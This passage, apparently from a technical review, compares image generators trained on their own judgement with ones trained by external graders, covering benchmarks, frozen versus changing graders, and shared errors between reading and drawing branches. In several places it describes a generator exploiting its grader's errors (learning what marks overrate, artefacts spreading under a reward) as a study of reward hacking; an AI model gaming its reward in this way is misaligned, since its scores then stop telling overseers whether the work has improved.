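Most visual loops use marks, but training on them made the model worse on all three measures. Huang and colleagues blame noise and poor calibration. Five possible marks are also too few to tell 16 pictures apart. If fifteen get a 4 and one gets a 5 by chance, training favours the one that got the 5.

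Marks can still work in other set-ups. SRUM marks regions separately and uses a constant to limit change. UniCorn has BAGEL write 5,000 prompts, draw eight pictures for each, and mark every picture from 0 to 10 after reasoning through a set of criteria. It then fine-tunes BAGEL on the best pictures and on exercises in captioning, judging and correcting pictures. BAGEL's score rose from 82.2 to 88.5 on T2I-CompBench and from 50 to 55 on WISE, which tests general knowledge. Both methods collect the marks before training, whereas Huang and colleagues' model drew new pictures at every step and could drift towards whatever the marks overrated.

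### Does a model's own score suit its own pictures?

Three of these studies also trained the same generator with an external grader. For SRUM and Self-SpectraReward, the table shows the best result that the same method achieved with an external grader.

| Method and benchmark | Before training | Own judgement | External grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRUM, T2I-CompBench | 84.46 | 88.37 | 88.01 (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) |
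| Self-SpectraReward, GenEval | 84.0 | 89.5 | 88.7 (Gemma3-12B-Pretrain) |
| Self-SpectraReward, TIIF-Bench, short | 75.2 | 85.1 | 85.2 (Qwen3-VL-30B) |
| Self-SpectraReward, TIIF-Bench, long | 78.6 | 84.3 | 84.8 (Qwen3-VL-30B) |
| UniCorn, WISE | 50.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 (Qwen3-VL-235B) |
| UniCorn, OneIG-EN | 36.1 | 42.6 | 44.9 (Qwen3-VL-235B) |

The model's own judgement did about as well as that of much larger models. Self-SpectraReward beat Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest external grader Huang and colleagues tried, on all three measures. But most of the differences are about one point or less, too small to show that either kind of grader is better.

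Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's own score suits its pictures because its reading and generating branches learned from the same data and share parts of the network. A result in their appendix gives this some support. BAGEL's reading branch can receive a picture in two forms, one from an encoder designed for understanding and one from the encoder used for generation. Without the second form, BAGEL's GenEval result fell from 89.5 to 87.8, slightly below the best external grader's. The advantage of self-grading on this benchmark therefore seems to depend on a form of the picture that the external graders didn't receive.

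The generator's encoding may preserve details that help the reader identify objects, but it may also contain patterns that people can't see and that raise the score. The higher GenEval score favours the first explanation for objects, counts and positions.

BAGEL's reading branch may also be good at this kind of scoring whichever model made the picture. Prompt probability depends on the ability to match pictures with captions, which later training can weaken. A version of Gemma 3 without instruction training graded better than the instruction-trained version on two of the three measures and equally well on the third. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have BAGEL grade another model's pictures and train that model on the grades. If that model improved as much as BAGEL did, BAGEL's success wouldn't depend on judging its own work.

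A second generator, OmniGen2, gave a similar result. It averaged 79.70 over four measures before training, 83.72 after training with Qwen3-VL-30B as grader, and 84.85 after training with its own reading branch as grader, which has only 3 billion parameters. Training with Qwen3-VL-30B gave slightly better scores on two of the measures, and most of the gap in the average came from long prompts.

Jin and colleagues make the stronger claim that BAGEL is better calibrated than an external grader. Its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the final evaluator, Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.43 for the external grader. The external graders came from the same model family as the evaluator, which should have given them an advantage and makes BAGEL's result more impressive. But these figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't show that BAGEL's judgement matches human judgement.

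An external critic can be clearly better than the model itself when the model learns from written criticism. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-Image, which uses a Qwen VLM to interpret its prompts. A fixed Qwen critic inspects each draft and rewrites the prompt to fix the draft's faults. A copy of the generator receives the revised prompt, and the generator learns to imitate the copy's changes at each step using only the original prompt.

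The GenEval score rose from 0.747 to 0.808 with the Qwen critic and to 0.882 with GPT-5.6-Luna, more than twice the gain. The quality of a written correction is limited by the critic's diagnosis, so a stronger model may help more here than it does when the reward is the probability of a prompt.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The main results in these studies come from automatic graders. Qwen2.5-VL graded those for SRUM, and GPT-4.1 graded TIIF-Bench for Self-SpectraReward and a harder version of GenEval for GvU. Wu and colleagues report a score called HumanPref, but it comes from Gemini rather than people.

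Scores from different papers also aren't directly comparable. Han and colleagues report that UniCorn raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 78 to 82, but in Huang and colleagues' set-up, BAGEL scored 84 before any training. Someone who compared the two trained models would mistake this difference in starting scores for an effect of training.

Gains on several benchmarks are better evidence of improvement than a large gain on one. When Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 directly on GenEval's score, its GenEval result rose from 79.8 to 92.8, but its TIIF-Bench score for long prompts rose only from 73.2 to 75.3. The model learned to follow prompts more generally when it was trained on prompt probability instead, with Qwen3-VL-8B as grader. Its GenEval score rose less, to 85.7, but its TIIF-Bench score for long prompts rose to 84.6.

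Even a general improvement in following prompts doesn't mean the pictures look better. Most of the benchmarks check whether the requested objects, counts, colours, positions and text appear, and prompt probability rewards the same things. If two pictures both show two cats, nothing in the formula directly favours the one with better lighting or a more natural pose. Huang and colleagues say their score doesn't directly optimise aesthetics or safety, and may miss things a prompt only implies, such as steam rising from hot coffee. Jin and colleagues list the prompt "Generate a particularly beautiful chair" among SRUM's failures.

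Training on a reward that doesn't measure appearance can still change how pictures look. Artefacts could spread here as they did under HPSv2, because a picture can contain them and still match its prompt. UniEvo-VL offers limited evidence against a decline in visual quality. With the Qwen critic, Gemini's rating of visual quality rose from 8.48 to 8.79 on the GenEval prompts and barely changed on prompts for rendering text, going from 9.07 to 9.06.

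Average scores can also rise while work that was already good gets worse. Wu and colleagues divided their prompts by how well the untrained model had done on them. Most of the gains came from the hard prompts, while scores on the easy ones fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100. The critic triggers a revision only when it finds a fault, so good drafts contribute nothing to the training.

On the pricing page, this kind of reward would give a high score to any screenshot from which a reader could recover the three plans and the billing switch. If the request never mentions style, a polished page would probably score little higher than a plain one.

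### Frozen and changing graders

A generator can exploit a frozen grader's errors, but the grading standard stays the same throughout training. If the grader is also changing, a higher score may mean that the pictures have improved or that the grader now gives similar pictures higher scores.

SRUM offers the most protection against the second problem. It freezes the reading branch while that branch scores the pictures, and it stores the scores before training begins. The grader never scores pictures made during training, so the generator can't learn by trial and error what the grader overrates. A biased score will still influence training, but only through pictures the model had already made. However, the stored scores can't correct any new faults that training introduces.

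It is less clear whether the grader changes during training in the two methods that use prompt probability. Huang and colleagues define their general score with a frozen model, but their notation for the self-grading version gives both branches the same weights. Pan and colleagues use the same notation for GvU. This notation suggests that the grader could change, but neither set of equations is conclusive.

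The training rule in GvU makes high-scoring pictures more probable. It doesn't directly reward the reading branch for giving higher scores, so any change in how that branch grades would be a side effect of shared weights.

An experiment with UniCorn shows how large this side effect can be. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL only on its best pictures, its short-prompt score on TIIF-Bench, a drawing benchmark, rose from 71.0 to 72.3. But its score on the perception part of MME, a test of image understanding, fell from 1685 to 311. The model could no longer have reliably graded pictures for another round, and someone checking only TIIF-Bench would have missed this.

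Adding the captioning, judging and correction exercises prevented the collapse and left the MME score at 1660. But the judging exercises train BAGEL to reproduce its own earlier verdicts, so they can preserve its mistakes along with its ability to judge. Han and colleagues ran only one round of this process and left repeated rounds to future work.

A developer can check whether the grader is changing by having it rescore a fixed set of old pictures during training. If a picture of five cats gradually scores higher for the prompt "photo of two cats", the grader has changed. A uniform rise in scores doesn't affect training, but a rise only for pictures with certain errors would do harm.

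Researchers can also let both branches learn while keeping the grader outside them. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhou, Gan and Wang, 2026) does this with a method called MATE. One branch produces several candidates, such as four descriptions of a picture. The other branch attempts the reverse task, here drawing each description, and trains on the candidate it handles worst. The difficult outputs then become starting material for the next epoch.

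Fixed scoring functions from UnifiedReward, a separate reward model, and SigLIP, a network that compares images, determine which candidates are acceptable and how well each attempt matches. Because these functions are fixed, the branches can challenge each other without changing the criteria for success. On Janus-Pro-1B, a small unified model, the method raised the GenEval score by 2.4 points, the score on the long-prompt benchmark DPG-Bench by 1.7, and the average score across nine image-understanding tests by 0.7. Zhou and colleagues ran each training condition once, so they treat differences of less than a point on GenEval with caution.

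MATE is not purely self-grading, because the model creates the challenges but another model does the grading. Its fixed graders also make errors. Each new output has to match only the previous one, so small errors that pass the check could accumulate over repeated conversions between descriptions and pictures.

### When both branches make the same mistake

If both branches make the same mistake, the reward can favour the wrong picture. A model that confuses left and right, for example, might draw a cat on the wrong side of a dog and then score that picture higher than a correct one. Training would make the error more common, and freezing the grader wouldn't help, because it already had the error before training began.

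One of SRUM's failure cases shows how this could happen. The prompt assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to an apple, a banana and a watermelon, then asks for the fruit that corresponds to 1 + 3 − 2 + 1. The answer is 3, a watermelon, but the model drew an apple. Jin and colleagues explain that the language model got the sum wrong. If the same language model judged the picture by repeating that calculation, it would accept the apple.

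Some tests can't detect this problem. Han and colleagues introduced UniCycle, a benchmark in which a model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about what it drew. Another model compares the answers with the prompt and the expected answers. If the prompt asks for two cups and the model draws three but counts two, it passes. UniCorn scored 46.5 on UniCycle, compared with 40.0 for the version whose training data came from Qwen3-VL-235B. Han and colleagues take this as evidence for self-training, but a higher score could also mean that the model's mistakes in answering match its mistakes in drawing more often.

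With Self-SpectraReward, BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 74.1 to 84.4 for counting and from 71.0 to 81.5 for position. Training on the reading branch's scores would not have produced such gains if that branch had usually shared the making branch's errors on the properties GenEval measures. But 15.6 percent of the counting pictures and 18.5 percent of the position pictures were still wrong. The making branch may have been unable to draw them correctly, or the reading branch may have accepted the errors.

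To tell these apart, researchers could collect pictures that fail an external check and compare the model's scores for them with its scores for correct pictures from the same prompts. If the wrong pictures scored lower, that would mean the model recognises the error but hasn't learned to avoid it, so more training might help. If they scored the same or higher, more training on the same reward could make things worse. Huang and colleagues offer evidence for only two errors that they chose, five cats instead of two and a chair instead of a guitar, where the correct pictures scored higher on average over four pairs.

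The comparison should also include another model's pictures with the same errors. This would show whether the reader is worse at spotting faults in its own work, as the models in the medical-image experiment were.
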